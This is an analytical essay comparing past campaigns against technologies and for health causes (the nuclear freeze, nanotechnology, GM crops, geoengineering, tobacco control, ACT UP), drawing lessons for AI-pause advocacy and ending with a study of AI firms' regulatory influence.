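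PauseAI expects a visible public mandate to help bring about a pause. The freeze had one, in polls, referendums and a large House majority, and still did not get its demand. Organisers described their support as "a mile wide and an inch deep". In one *New York Times*/CBS poll, 72% of Americans favoured a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed if it would leave the Soviets ahead. Supporters could also vote for Reagan, and members of Congress could vote for both the freeze and the MX missile, with little political consequence. A campaign for an AI pause could have the same problem if it counts its supporters without asking how many would change their vote over the issue. The wording of the demand also matters, because politicians could satisfy the call for a freeze with a resolution full of exceptions, whereas the 1992 law cut off funding for nuclear tests.

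## Why opposition to nanotechnology did not stop it

Few people now remember the campaign against nanotechnology, which had far less public support than the nuclear freeze. Nanotechnology is the making and use of materials and devices measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. In 2002 the ETC Group, a small Canadian organisation, asked governments to halt production of new nanomaterials, and none did. Yet the ETC Group was also one of the groups that had just helped to keep genetically modified (GM) crops out of most of Europe, and in 2011 it opposed a British geoengineering experiment that scientists later cancelled.

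### Particles on sale and machines nobody had built

Opponents worried about self-replicating machines, which nobody had built, and engineered nanoparticles, which were already on sale in consumer products. Some materials behave differently at the nanoscale, partly because small particles have more surface area for their mass, so they react more readily. Titanium dioxide becomes transparent, which makes it attractive for sunscreen. ETC Group's *No Small Matter!* (2002) also listed paints, fabrics and a tennis racquet made with carbon nanotubes, and reported that one American company had shipped more than 250 tons of zinc oxide nanoparticles in a year. American regulators had decided that nanoscale titanium dioxide was a grade of an approved ingredient rather than a new ingredient.

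There was some evidence of risk. In March 2002 researchers from Rice University told the US Environmental Protection Agency that nanoparticles had accumulated in the livers of laboratory animals and entered living cells. One of them, Mark Wiesner, wondered whether carbon nanotubes, which are long and needle-like, would be "the next asbestos". He also thought they posed little threat for the time being, because they tend to clump together.

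The fear of self-replicating machines came from *Engines of Creation* (1986), in which the engineer K. Eric Drexler imagined "assemblers" that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He used the term "grey goo" for what might happen if they multiplied out of control and destroyed all life. Michael Crichton's thriller *Prey* brought a similar catastrophe to a mass audience in November 2002, as Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers* noted.

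### The demand for a moratorium

The ETC Group made its name in the 1990s, when it was called RAFI, by attacking seeds engineered to grow into sterile crops. It nicknamed them "Terminator" seeds, and in 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell them. In 2002 the group urged the heads of state about to meet in Johannesburg to declare an immediate moratorium on commercial production of new nanomaterials, but they did not declare one.

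ETC Group's *The Big Down* (2003) repeated the demand and added that molecular manufacturing, which Drexler had imagined, must not go ahead even in the laboratory until society had understood and assessed it. According to Semiconductor Digest (2003), the group's director, Pat Mooney, cared most about a third demand, an international convention for evaluating new technologies. He also said that the moratorium could be short if scientists agreed on safety protocols and government oversight. Anyone classifying the campaign as a success or failure has to decide whether to look for a halt, a convention or safety rules.

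The group made its case easier to dismiss by treating particles and machines together. Glenn Harlan Reynolds, a law professor, compared a ban on molecular manufacturing to "a moratorium on faster-than-light travel", because nobody was doing it. That was a fair reply about assemblers, but it didn't answer the question about sunscreen. His only argument about nanomaterials was that regulators should judge them by their characteristics, not by how companies make them.

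The American and Australian branches of Friends of the Earth published reports on nanoparticles in sunscreens and cosmetics in 2006 and in food in 2008. The Australian branch also called for a moratorium and issued guides to sunscreens whose makers said they contained no nanoparticles. Nanoparticles were a more concrete target than molecular manufacturing, but campaigning against them could discourage sunscreen use. In a later survey for the Australian government, some people said that worry about nanoparticles made them less likely to use any sunscreen, in a country with one of the world's highest rates of skin cancer.

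### Britain's inquiry

In June 2003, five months after *The Big Down*, the British government asked the country's leading scientific and engineering academies to investigate nanotechnology. Corporate Watch (2004), a campaigning research group, thought the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, wanted to "park" the controversy by having eminent scientists declare the technology safe.

In July 2004, the Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they saw "no case for the moratorium" and no evidence that anyone would build self-replicating machines in the foreseeable future. But they accepted much of the campaigners' argument about nanoparticles. They wanted regulators to treat them as new chemicals and assess their safety before companies put them in consumer products, and manufacturers to name them on ingredients lists. They also recommended banning the use of loose nanoparticles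 to clean up polluted groundwater until research showed that the benefits outweighed the risks.

Corporate Watch thought the findings vindicated the critics. In *Nanotech* (2004), ETC Group likewise welcomed governments' admission, made "reluctantly and belatedly", that existing safety rules might be inadequate. The campaigners had failed to get a moratorium, but they could now quote Britain's most respected scientists in support of stricter rules.

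The inquiry's survey also found little public awareness of nanotechnology. Only 29% of people said they had heard of it, and 19% could offer some definition. Of those who could, 68% expected it to improve life and 4% expected it to make life worse, so fewer than one respondent in a hundred could define nanotechnology and expected harm from it.

### Grenoble and the French debates

The fiercest opposition came from Grenoble. Local authorities and the French Atomic Energy Commission invested €193 million between 2002 and 2005 in Minatec, a large nanotechnology research centre, without public debate before the main decisions, according to Bensaude-Vincent's *From Nano Backlash to Public Indifference* (2021). A small group called Pièces et Main d'œuvre ("parts and labour") began attacking the project in pamphlets. It objected less to toxic particles than to the power of officials, scientists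 and the military to choose technologies for everyone else.

The protests peaked when Minatec opened in June 2006. Protesters claimed that more than a thousand people turned out, in a report reproduced in Foresight Institute's *French nanotech center opening delayed by large protest*, but the French article *Opinion publique et nanotechnologies* put the number of discontented residents at a few dozen. The centre opened despite the protests, and by 2010 people working there were publishing 1,600 articles and filing 300 patents a year, according to the Atomic Energy Commission's own account (CEA, 2010).

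In October 2009 an independent commission began a national debate on nanotechnology, with 17 public meetings planned. Pièces et Main d'œuvre (2009) refused to take part. It accused the organisers of such consultations of following a motto it attributed to France Telecom, that making people participate means making them accept. In Marseille, protesters clapped, whistled and threw paper balls for more than half an hour, until the panel retreated to a private room and continued by webcast. By then, four meetings had been closed to the public and nine had been held successfully, according to Chemistry World's *Protestors have caused the public to be banned from nanotechnology debates*. Marie-Christine Gamberini of Friends of the Earth complained that the debates were avoiding important questions about toxicity, privacy and weapons.

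The protesters had a point, since the government was asking for opinions after it had committed the money. Marc Sentis, a laser scientist on the Marseille panel, accepted part of this criticism. But he remembered that the French had never had the chance to debate nuclear power, and he thought people who refused to discuss the issues had little hope of changing anything.

The government took two years to announce its response, two websites that it never built. Bensaude-Vincent was not a neutral observer, because she was president of VivAgora, an association whose own, calmer debates had been overshadowed by the national one. But she blames the government as well as the activists. In Pièces et Main d'œuvre's *Révélations*, the activists called the national debate a fiasco but admitted that nanotechnology was still advancing. They had stopped meetings about the research but had not slowed it.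 When activists disrupted the first of nine planned meetings on synthetic biology in 2013, the organisers cancelled the rest.

In August 2011 an extremist group hostile to nanotechnology sent a letter bomb that injured two academics at a university near Mexico City. Mexican universities tightened their security, and nanotechnology research continued.

### Labels, registers and research

The opponents' clearest gains came in Europe. Since 2013, cosmetics companies in the European Union have had to print the word "nano" beside nanomaterials in their ingredient lists, and a similar rule for food took effect in 2014. France has since 2013 required companies to declare the nanomaterials they make, import or distribute. It also banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring in 2020, and the EU followed in 2022. Under EU chemicals law, companies must now provide specific safety data on nanoscale forms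 of a substance. The British academies had wanted these forms treated as new substances, but the law does not do this.

It is hard to establish how much of this the campaigners caused. The US Environmental Protection Agency held its meeting on nanoparticles before the ETC Group first called for a moratorium, so official interest in the risks did not begin with the campaign. The British inquiry followed the campaign and recommended labels nine years before they became compulsory on cosmetics. The campaigners may therefore have helped bring about the labels, but the academies might have recommended them anyway. Bosso (2024) contrasts nanotechnology with the synthetic pesticides of the post-war years, which came into use without comparable government-funded research into their dangers.

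Nobody won a general moratorium or Mooney's convention. The American federal government has spent about $45 billion on nanotechnology since 2001, by the highest estimate in *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s. What can we learn?*. The British government did not fund the toxicology centre the academies had asked for. Bensaude-Vincent reports that regulators still struggle to give clear verdicts on common nanoparticles.

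### GM crops in Europe and the United States

Charlie Harrison, who has taken part in AI protests, studied the European campaign against GM crops for lessons about AI and surveyed six historians about it. In Harrison's account, most Europeans took little notice of genetic modification until 1996, when GM crops arrived during the mad cow disease scandal. The cloning of Dolly the sheep became news in February 1997. Neither story had any logical connection with GM food, but press coverage grew and became more hostile. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

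Several governments then banned crops that the EU had approved. Friends of the Earth and other groups pressured supermarkets, and by the spring of 1999 the main European chains had removed GM ingredients from their products. That June five governments refused to accept new approvals. The EU approved no more GM crops until 2004, and in 2018 European farmers grew them on about 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

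Harrison found no protest in the late 1990s that drew tens of thousands of people. The campaigners' advantages were Green parties in government, a coalition that included farmers, consumers and religious groups, and rules that let a few countries block a decision for all. The supermarkets' retreat helped, but it strengthened a trend that the national bans had already begun. Harrison also agreed with a reader that Europe had regulated GM crops too heavily. If so, the campaign shows how a movement can win, but also that it can win when it is wrong.

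The same cause failed in the United States. American regulators decided in 1992 that most GM foods needed no special approval, and by 1999 farmers were planting GM seed on about half of the country's soybean land. In September 2000 a coalition that included Friends of the Earth announced that taco shells contained StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animals. Companies recalled hundreds of products, but the government kept approving GM crops. Opponents won only smaller victories. Monsanto shelved its GM wheat in 2004, when farmers feared losing export customers, and Congress passed a labelling law in 2016.

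The European and American campaigns are close to a matched comparison, because they involved the same technology, the same companies and some of the same campaigners. Harrison attributes part of the difference in outcome to institutions, since European campaigners could pressure many national governments while American ones faced a few federal agencies. One study that Harrison cites found that citizens' groups and companies each succeeded about 60% of the time when they lobbied in Europe. In the United States, citizens' groups succeeded 40% of the time and companies 89%.

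### Preparing for the next GM controversy

Promoters of nanotechnology closely studied the European opposition to GM crops. *From Bio to Nano*, by Kearnes, Grove-White and colleagues, describes how people in the field came to treat GM crops as "a cautionary tale". The American government's nanotechnology programme expected social scientists to help forestall public resistance, according to *The larger world of nano* in Physics Today. Hepburn's *Bio to Nano* (2006) complained that public relations firms were already doing good business in early consultation as a way to reduce the risk of a backlash.

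Kearnes and colleagues thought the lesson was harder than this. Britain had set up a safety system for GM crops before any were on sale, and its designers considered it precautionary. But its advisory committee assessed crops one at a time and only for direct risks. The committee's former chair told the researchers that approving a single GM maize was easy, but that nobody had a way to judge the combined effect if every farmer grew such crops. People who objected to corporate control of food, or to losing their choice of what to eat, had no official place to say so. They argued about safety instead, and reassurances about safety did not satisfy them.

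The promoters may also have prepared for a backlash that was never likely. Ronald Sandler and William Kay argued that the comparison with GM food exaggerated the risk, according to Foresight Institute's *Nanotech issues not like GMO controversy*. If they were right, the absence of a backlash is no evidence that the consultations worked.

### Two cancelled geoengineering tests

Geoengineering is deliberate intervention in the climate, such as spraying particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. In 2011 a British project called SPICE planned to float a balloon one kilometre above a disused airfield in Norfolk and pump about 150 litres of water up to it through a hose. The engineers wanted to see how the hose would behave, and the water could not affect the climate. The ETC Group organised an open letter against the test, and more than 50 organisations signed it. The research councils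 funding the project postponed the test that September, and in May 2012 the project's leader, Matthew Watson, called it off.

Watson's stated reasons for cancelling were the lack of rules for such experiments and a patent application that created a conflict of interest. The ETC Group had complained about the lack of rules, so it may have influenced the decision. But the project's own overseers also had doubts, and a panel appointed by the research councils had already asked the scientists to do more to consult the public. The cancellation therefore doesn't prove that an open letter works, though a campaigner could easily present it that way.

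Harvard's SCoPEx project ended in a similar way. Its scientists planned to test a balloon over northern Sweden in 2021 without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous people, objected together with Swedish environmental groups. The project's advisory committee recommended a delay, and Harvard abandoned the experiment in 2024.

Neither cancellation stopped the wider field. The rest of the SPICE research went ahead in laboratories and on computers, and in 2025 a British government agency announced nearly £57 million for research on cooling the climate, including outdoor experiments. The opponents' victory in 2012 may turn out to have only delayed such experiments.

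### Why the results differed

The ETC Group opposed GM crops, nanotechnology and SPICE with reports, open letters and calls for a moratorium, so its methods alone cannot explain why the results differed.

| Campaign | Alarming event | What opponents wanted stopped | Allies in a position to stop it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, Europe | Mad cow disease, Dolly the sheep | A few crops and food ingredients | National governments, supermarkets | No new approvals until 2004 |
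| GM crops, United States | StarLink recall | The same, but already widely grown | Few | No moratorium; later a labelling law |
| Nanotechnology | Magic Nano spray | Thousands of unrelated materials | Few | Labels, registers, safety research |
| SPICE | None | One balloon test | The funders' review panel | Test cancelled |

Nanotechnology had at least one candidate for a triggering event like mad cow disease in the campaign against GM food. In March 2006 about a hundred people in Germany reported breathing problems after using a bathroom spray called Magic Nano, and the ETC Group renewed its call for a moratorium. Tests later showed that the spray contained no nanoparticles, but that need not have stopped the incident from helping the movement, since mad cow disease had nothing to do with GM food. StarLink did involve a GM crop, and it produced no moratorium either. If people call an event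 a trigger only when a movement succeeds after it, the explanation is true by definition and cannot help predict the next trigger.

The success of opposition to a technology seems to depend on whether some identifiable decision-maker can give it up without losing much. Shoppers could reject GM soya, and supermarkets could replace it at little cost because it offered their customers no obvious benefit. Nobody could boycott nanotechnology as a whole, which covered computer chips, tyres, paint and medicine. Bensaude-Vincent describes how nanotechnology disappeared from public view as researchers dispersed into separate fields with names like photonics. The opponents' record supports this explanation, because they gained most on cosmetics and food, which people put on or in their bodies. SPICE had no customers, but the research councils that paid for it could halt a single test.

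Britain consulted early and fairly calmly, while the French debates ended in uproar, but in both countries nanotechnology went ahead and the public lost interest. Good consultation was therefore not necessary for the technology to survive. It may still have shaped the rules, since the British academies' recommendations on labelling resemble what Europe later adopted. With SPICE, the demand for consultation helped the opponents.

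**Weak allies.** *The Big Down* named only five organisations that were watching the field, including the ETC Group itself and Drexler's Foresight Institute, which strongly favoured nanotechnology. Even people who took the dangers seriously rejected a halt. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology published *Shutdown of nanotech irresponsible and dangerous, says CRN* in 2003, and Foresight Institute's *Opposition to Nanotechnology* quotes the environmental writer Douglas Mulhall as saying that "a moratorium isn't going to happen". The campaign lacked allies like Europe's Green ministers. But politicians and large organisations prefer to join campaigns that already have support, so the lack of allies may have been a result of the campaign's weakness as well as a cause.

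### A danger that did not arrive as forecast

The remaining explanation is that nanotechnology was less dramatic than either side expected. The ETC Group had largely accepted the promoters' forecasts. It expected "bionic organisms" and a market of more than $1 trillion by 2015, and argued that dismissing research with so much money behind it would be "bad science".

Drexler's assemblers never appeared. Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, argued that they could not work as described because their "fingers", being made of atoms, would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction takes place and would stick to the atoms they handled. *Nanotechnology was the AI of the 2000s* concludes that Smalley's side of the argument won in practice. Nanotechnology's successes came from chemistry, in which molecules arrange themselves under the right conditions. They include the quantum dots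 in some television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, and hardly anyone who uses them thinks of them as nanotechnology.

This makes the campaign hard to evaluate. The ETC Group demanded that molecular manufacturing not proceed, and it did not, but the outcome would almost certainly have been the same without the campaign because chemical obstacles prevented anyone from building assemblers. A researcher who checked only whether the demand was met would wrongly record a success. The call for a moratorium on nanoparticles failed. Yet people had little reason to join a campaign against products that were doing them no obvious harm, and the labels and safety research may have been a reasonable response to a moderate risk. If the products did not need to be stopped, the failure to stop them is weak evidence against the campaign's methods.

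No one can tell how the campaign against nanotechnology would have fared if the technology had done what its promoters promised. Working assemblers might have given the campaign the alarming event, visible target and powerful allies it lacked. In that case, it lacked those advantages because the danger never materialized. Working assemblers might also have attracted so much money and military interest that no campaign could have stopped them. AI already does much of what its makers forecast, so AI campaigners cannot assume that the public will lose interest, as it did with nanotechnology, or that rising alarm will be enough to win.

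## Setbacks inside tobacco control and ACT UP

Tobacco control and ACT UP are famous successes, and short accounts of such movements tend to leave out the campaigns they lost. *Changing the Story on Health and Racial Equity* presents tobacco control as a movement that changed how people talked about smoking and so prepared the way for taxes and smoke-free laws. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Gun Marches Won't Matter Unless We Learn From Past Social Change Wins* recommends it as a model to people who want stricter gun laws. These accounts are accurate but incomplete. A movement that lasts for decades runs many separate campaigns, and the same people often use the same tactics in the losing campaigns as in the winning ones.

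### Cigarette bans that states repealed

The first American movement against cigarettes won bans on their sale in 15 states between the 1890s and 1921. Almost no modern campaigner would ask for such a law. Lucy Page Gaston, a teacher who had worked in the temperance movement, founded the Anti-Cigarette League in Chicago in 1899. Reformers like her thought cigarettes harmed young people's morals as well as their health.

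By 1927 every one of those states had repealed its ban. Many shopkeepers had ignored the laws, and in the First World War the army and charities supplied cigarettes to soldiers, which made smoking look patriotic. States also discovered that they could tax cigarettes, as Iowa did when it repealed its ban in 1921. Annual consumption in the United States rose from about 54 cigarettes per person in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963. A researcher who stopped counting laws in 1921 would have ranked Gaston's movement among the most successful of its time.

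### From the 1964 report to the 2009 Act

On 11 January 1964 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men and called for "appropriate remedial action". *Social Movements as Catalysts for Policy Change* (Nathanson 1999) describes how little followed. The Federal Trade Commission proposed warning labels within a week, and some states began to pass their own labelling laws, but in 1965 Congress required a mild warning and forbade states to demand a stronger one. The American Medical Association refused to endorse the committee's report. Between 1966 and 1976 Congress exempted tobacco from five laws on packaging, drugs, consumer safety and dangerous substances.

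The 1965 law was a defeat by the campaigners' own standard, since they thought at the time that it did more for the tobacco companies than for smokers. But it also required the Surgeon General to report every year on smoking and health, a clause that attracted little notice. Campaigners later used these reports, which Nathanson thinks did a great deal to keep the movement going through the 1970s and 1980s.

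From 1954 to the mid-1990s, smokers and their families filed more than 800 claims against tobacco companies and collected nothing. In 1988 a jury awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, who had died of lung cancer, but an appeal court overturned the award and the family eventually gave up. In the same case, the Supreme Court ruled in 1992 that the federal law on warning labels, a measure campaigners had wanted, blocked many claims that companies had failed to warn smokers.

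Lawsuits against tobacco companies began to work when states became the plaintiffs. Juries had tended to blame smokers for choosing to smoke, but that objection did not apply to a state. In 1994, Mississippi sued to recover what it had spent on treating smokers. In the same year, internal documents became public showing that companies had privately acknowledged the dangers of their product decades earlier. In November 1998, 46 states settled with the main companies for about $206 billion over 25 years.

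Congress had rejected a national law five months earlier. In 1997 the companies had offered to accept federal regulation and pay $368.5 billion in return for limits on lawsuits. Some campaigners thought this was the best deal they could get, and others called it a sellout. The bill that reached the Senate was harsher than the deal, so the companies turned against it and spent about $40 million on advertising. On 17 June 1998 its supporters won 57 votes, three fewer than they needed to end debate.

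In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no authority over tobacco. Congress granted that authority in June 2009, 45 years after the Surgeon General's report. Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, supported the Act, and its rivals complained that limits on advertising would protect the market leader. The Act forbids the FDA to ban cigarettes altogether, and its ban on flavourings exempted menthol.

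About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, 21% in 2009 and 11% in 2023. Two thirds of the decline therefore came before Congress gave an agency broad power over cigarettes in 2009. The decline also varied by education. Nathanson found that people who had not finished high school smoked about as much in 1994 as highly educated people had in 1966.

### Tactics that lost before they won

Several tactics appear in both the losing and the winning years, so using them cannot by itself explain the victories.

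| Tactic | Defeat | Later success | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | 15 states banned sales, then repealed the bans | By 1995, 30 states restricted smoking in restaurants | The laws limited where people smoked, not what they bought |
| Regulation in California | Statewide measures failed in 1978 and 1980 | Many cities and counties passed ordinances | The industry had less influence over local councils |
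| Lawsuits | Smokers collected nothing for forty years | The states' settlement of 1998 | The plaintiffs had not smoked, and internal documents were public |
| Federal regulation | The Senate bill of 1998 | The 2009 Act | Philip Morris was in favour, and Democrats controlled Congress |

Nathanson gives most weight to a change in how campaigners described the danger. In the 1960s the American Cancer Society told people the facts and left the decision to them. It avoided attacking tobacco companies, partly because its branches in tobacco-growing states feared losing donations. In 1971 Clara Gouin, whose father had died of lung cancer, started the Group Against Smokers' Pollution (GASP) in her living room in Maryland. Gouin argued that smokers were harming other people, who had a right to clean air. This made American respect for individual freedom, which had protected smokers, a reason to restrict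 them.

GASP's budget never exceeded $10,000 a year, but a local lung association gave it office space and a mailing list. By 1974, GASP had more than 50 chapters. The share of Americans who believed that smoke endangered non-smokers rose from 46% in 1974 to 81% in 1987. Much of that rise came before the main scientific reports on second-hand smoke appeared in 1986. In 1978, pollsters working for the tobacco industry called the non-smokers' movement the greatest single threat to the industry's survival.

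This is good evidence that the new argument mattered, since the industry had no reason to flatter its opponents in private. But two other things changed that the movement did not cause. Tobacco-growing states began to send more Republicans to Congress and so lost control of committees that Democrats ran, and growers fell out with manufacturers over imported tobacco.

Local campaigns are better for comparing tactics, because one state can have many of them. *Evaluation of Community and Organizational Characteristics of Smoke-free Ordinance Campaigns* (Ahrens, Uebelher and Remington, 2005) covers 15 Wisconsin cities where campaigners tried to ban smoking in restaurants between 1992 and 2002. Experienced leaders ran eight of the nine winning campaigns but only two of the six losing ones. All nine winning campaigns had heavy newspaper coverage, and none of the losing ones did.

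Both groups also used a standard campaign method: finding supporters by telephone or postcard and asking them to contact the council. The winners had identified supporters equal to an average of 13% of local voters and the losers 9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A history of only the nine winners would have made this method look essential. Income made little difference, and the winning cities were in counties with slightly higher smoking rates.

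The result for leadership is less solid than it looks. If experience made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. The raters also knew the campaigns well, so they probably knew which had won. A leader may seem more capable after a victory, just as the bold decisions of Denrell's managers look visionary only after they succeed. Newspaper coverage is also hard to interpret, because editors may give more space to a campaign that is already doing well.

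### Smoking and guns

Nathanson compared tobacco control with the less successful gun control movement to explain why tobacco control had succeeded. Guns and cigarettes were both legal products that millions of Americans enjoyed and films glamorized. The modern campaigns against them began in the late 1960s and early 1970s, drew mainly white, middle-class supporters, and faced rich, well-connected opponents.

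By the late 1990s, tobacco control and gun control had produced very different results. More than 500 communities had restricted smoking by 1993. Congress passed a weakened gun law in 1968, loosened it in 1986, then passed two modest restrictions in 1993 and 1994. Meanwhile, 22 states had made it easier to carry a concealed weapon.

Nathanson attributes the difference between tobacco control and gun control to three conditions. Tobacco campaigners could point to a danger the public found credible, they had varied allies and local groups, and their opponents became vulnerable when political conditions changed. Medical authorities agreed that smoking kills, whereas researchers disagreed about guns, and about 40% of Americans thought that keeping a gun made a home safer. The American Lung Association helped GASP, but gun control had no comparable partner until police organisations joined it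 in the mid-1980s. Above all, the National Rifle Association (NRA) had a large and loyal membership, while the "smokers' rights" groups were little more than fronts for tobacco companies.

This matched comparison rules out some simple explanations, because both movements were middle-class, had wealthy enemies and suffered from internal quarrels, although Nathanson thinks the quarrels over guns were worse. But the movements differ in at least four important ways besides the constitutional protection of gun ownership, and two cases are too few to show which difference decided the result.

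The way Nathanson coded outcomes also favoured tobacco control, as she acknowledges. She judged each movement by its own goals, and tobacco campaigners agreed on theirs while gun control campaigners did not. She left out tobacco taxes and advertising, on which tobacco control had done less well, because gun control had no equivalent. She also suggested that gun control might be at an earlier point on the same path, which looks doubtful more than 25 years later. *Firearm Safety in a Country of Arms* describes majority support for measures such as background checks, but interest in reform peaks in the four days after a mass shooting and then fades, while conservative gun owners vote reliably. As with the nuclear freeze, many people agree with the demand but few change their vote over it.

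A larger set of cases gives some support to her point about the NRA. *Big Guns or Big Talk?* (2018) examined when states adopted concealed-weapons laws and found that the NRA influenced those laws, partly through public opinion. This makes countermobilisation a more plausible cause than it would be on the evidence of the two movements alone.

### How ACT UP learned to argue about drug trials

ACT UP, the AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power, formed in New York in March 1987. That month the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV, and its maker priced it at up to $10,000 a year. In a leaflet at its first protest, on Wall Street, ACT UP demanded the immediate release of eight experimental drugs, lower prices and an end to double-blind trials, in which neither patients nor doctors know who is getting the drug.

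Iris Long, a chemist with years of experience in drug research, told ACT UP members that they knew too little about how the system worked and began to teach them. Her students formed the Treatment and Data Committee. They read trial protocols, wrote a glossary of technical terms and learned enough immunology and statistics to argue with researchers.

The activists' best argument was that trials which ignored patients' needs produced bad data. Many trials excluded people who took other medicines, including drugs that prevented a deadly form of pneumonia. So desperate patients lied about what they were taking, or shared their pills so that everyone got at least some of the real drug. Relaxing the rules would give researchers more honest volunteers and results that applied to ordinary patients. The activists also wanted the FDA to accept earlier signs of benefit, such as a rise in the immune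 cells that HIV destroys, instead of waiting to see who died.

On 11 October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters in Maryland. Eight days later the agency announced faster procedures for drugs against life-threatening diseases. The protest may have sped up the process, but it cannot have started it, because a White House task force led by Vice-President George Bush had asked for such procedures that August. Activists, however, had been pressing for the change since 1987.

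The evidence is stronger for the "parallel track", which gave experimental drugs to patients who could not join a trial. Activists argued for it in detail, and Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's AIDS research, endorsed it in June 1989. That autumn patients began to receive ddI, a second AIDS drug, two years before the FDA approved it. In September 1989 ACT UP members chained themselves to a balcony at the New York Stock Exchange, and four days later AZT's maker cut the price by 20%. After a large protest at the National Institutes of Health in May 1990, activists gained seats on the committees that planned trials. In December 1992 the FDA adopted rules for "accelerated approval" based on early signs of benefit.

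Drug companies and conservatives who disliked regulation also wanted the FDA to move faster, which gave ACT UP powerful allies on this issue, though they agreed with the activists on almost nothing else. This was an unusual political advantage, and a campaign that asks a government to slow down a profitable industry does not have it.

### Demands ACT UP did not win

Getting drugs sooner helped only if the drugs worked. Of the eight drugs on the first leaflet, only ddC was ever approved to treat HIV, and doctors later stopped using it. The European Concorde trial compared people who took AZT as soon as they tested positive with people who waited until they fell ill. After three years, 92% of the first group and 94% of the second were alive, so early treatment with AZT alone had not prolonged lives. The first results, published in 1993, shook many activists' confidence in the approach they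 had fought for.

ACT UP failed to end double-blind trials, and some of its best-informed members came to think it should not have tried. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, asked the FDA not to approve saquinavir, the first of a new class of drugs called protease inhibitors, until a large trial had shown how well it worked. Other AIDS activists were furious. The FDA approved saquinavir in December 1995 and two stronger protease inhibitors in March 1996. Combined with older drugs, they were extremely effective, and the American death rate from HIV fell by 47% between 1996 and 1997.

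ACT UP's activists helped create the rules that let protease inhibitors reach patients quickly. They could not have known in 1987 that such drugs would exist, and most of the benefit depended on chemistry they did not control. If protease inhibitors had failed, historians might now describe ACT UP as the group that persuaded the FDA to approve weak drugs too soon.

ACT UP had less success with its wider demands. The United States did not adopt national health insurance or control the price of AIDS drugs. Congress banned federal money for needle exchanges in 1988 and has since lifted the ban only briefly or in part. ACT UP also campaigned for a large government project to find a cure, which led to a 1994 bill that never became law.

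### The split of 1992 and two histories of ACT UP

As members of the Treatment and Data Committee spent more time with officials and drug companies, others in ACT UP began to distrust them. Some activists opposed a trial of AZT in pregnant women because they thought researchers cared about the babies and not the mothers. Some members proposed halting meetings with government officials. In January 1992 much of the committee left and founded the Treatment Action Group, which chose its own members. Two years later the disputed trial showed that AZT reduced the share of babies infected with HIV from about 26% to 8%.

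ACT UP's weekly meetings in New York drew hundreds of people around 1990 but only a few dozen by the middle of the decade. Attendance fell partly because the chapter had split. Many members had also died, others were exhausted, and Bill Clinton's election in 1992 had raised hopes that officials would act without being pushed. The San Francisco chapter had split in 1990, and the group that kept the name later denied that HIV causes AIDS.

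Writers disagree about which part of ACT UP achieved the most. David France's documentary *How to Survive a Plague* (2012) focuses on a few men who taught themselves the science and won over the researchers. Sarah Schulman, a novelist and former member, objects to this version in *Let the Record Show* (2021), a history based on nearly 190 interviews. In Schulman's account, ACT UP succeeded because many small groups worked on different problems at once without having to agree. The official definition of AIDS left out several illnesses common among women, which kept many women from getting disability benefits. Women in ACT UP fought for four years to widen the definition, and the government changed it in January 1993. Other members gave out clean needles illegally, and a New York judge acquitted them in 1991.

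The two accounts partly explain different victories. The experts matter most if success means faster access to drugs, but the wider coalition matters more if success also includes benefits, housing and clean needles. Even on drugs, crowds were outside the building when the experts met officials, so their success does not show what experts can achieve alone. The Treatment Action Group kept its influence after splitting from ACT UP, but by then officials already knew its members and listened to them, so the split is a weak test of whether experts need crowds.

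Both histories also have literal survivorship bias. France followed people who had lived to see effective treatment, and Schulman and the filmmaker Jim Hubbard began recording their interviews in the early 2000s. Archive footage and papers provide some record of the members who had died, but those members could not answer questions about which tactics had worked.

### Diseases with weaker advocates

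In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked federal research money for 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007, whether or not their patients had strong advocates. Diseases with strong advocacy organisations received more money, according to Science Codex's *Patient-led advocacy has changed how US government funds medical research* (2012). *Can Private Money Buy Public Science?*, a study of rare diseases, found that groups that lobbied had more support in Congress.

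Some diseases make it harder for patients to build a movement. A disease that kills within months leaves them little time to campaign, whereas untreated HIV usually takes about ten years to cause AIDS, which gave ACT UP's members time to organise. Stigma is another obstacle, since people may blame patients with lung or liver disease for smoking or drinking.

Best found that advocacy changed how Congress thought about research as well as how much it spent. According to The Society Pages, politicians came to see patients rather than scientists as the beneficiaries of research funding. Whether the public thought those patients deserved help therefore mattered more. After AIDS became the best-funded disease, advocates for other diseases complained that it received too many dollars per death, and politicians began to use deaths to judge which diseases should get money. The success of some patient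 groups may therefore have left patients with stigmatised diseases worse off.

The study shows a correlation, which could arise because promising science attracts both advocates and money. According to Swarthmore College's *Spending Strategy*, Best found in her later book *Common Enemies* (2019) that disease campaigns mostly avoid stigmatised illnesses and controversial goals, and that HIV/AIDS was the exception. Organisers who treat ACT UP as a typical patient movement are therefore modelling their work on an unusual case.

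### What AI writers borrow from tobacco

Some writers on AI policy draw mainly on what the tobacco industry did, and only secondarily on how campaigners responded. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a 2026 study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, lists 27 ways AI companies influence the rules that govern them, from lobbying to hiring former officials, and counts 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common justification for weak rules, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 articles.

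The count depends heavily on how Birhane and colleagues chose their articles. They took 25 from a collection they had made of articles about industry influence, and the other 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the hand-picked articles and 3% of the Reuters ones. Two people read each article, and at first they agreed completely on only 21 of the 100, although they settled most differences by discussion. The team says its figures do not show whether any of this influence changed a regulation.

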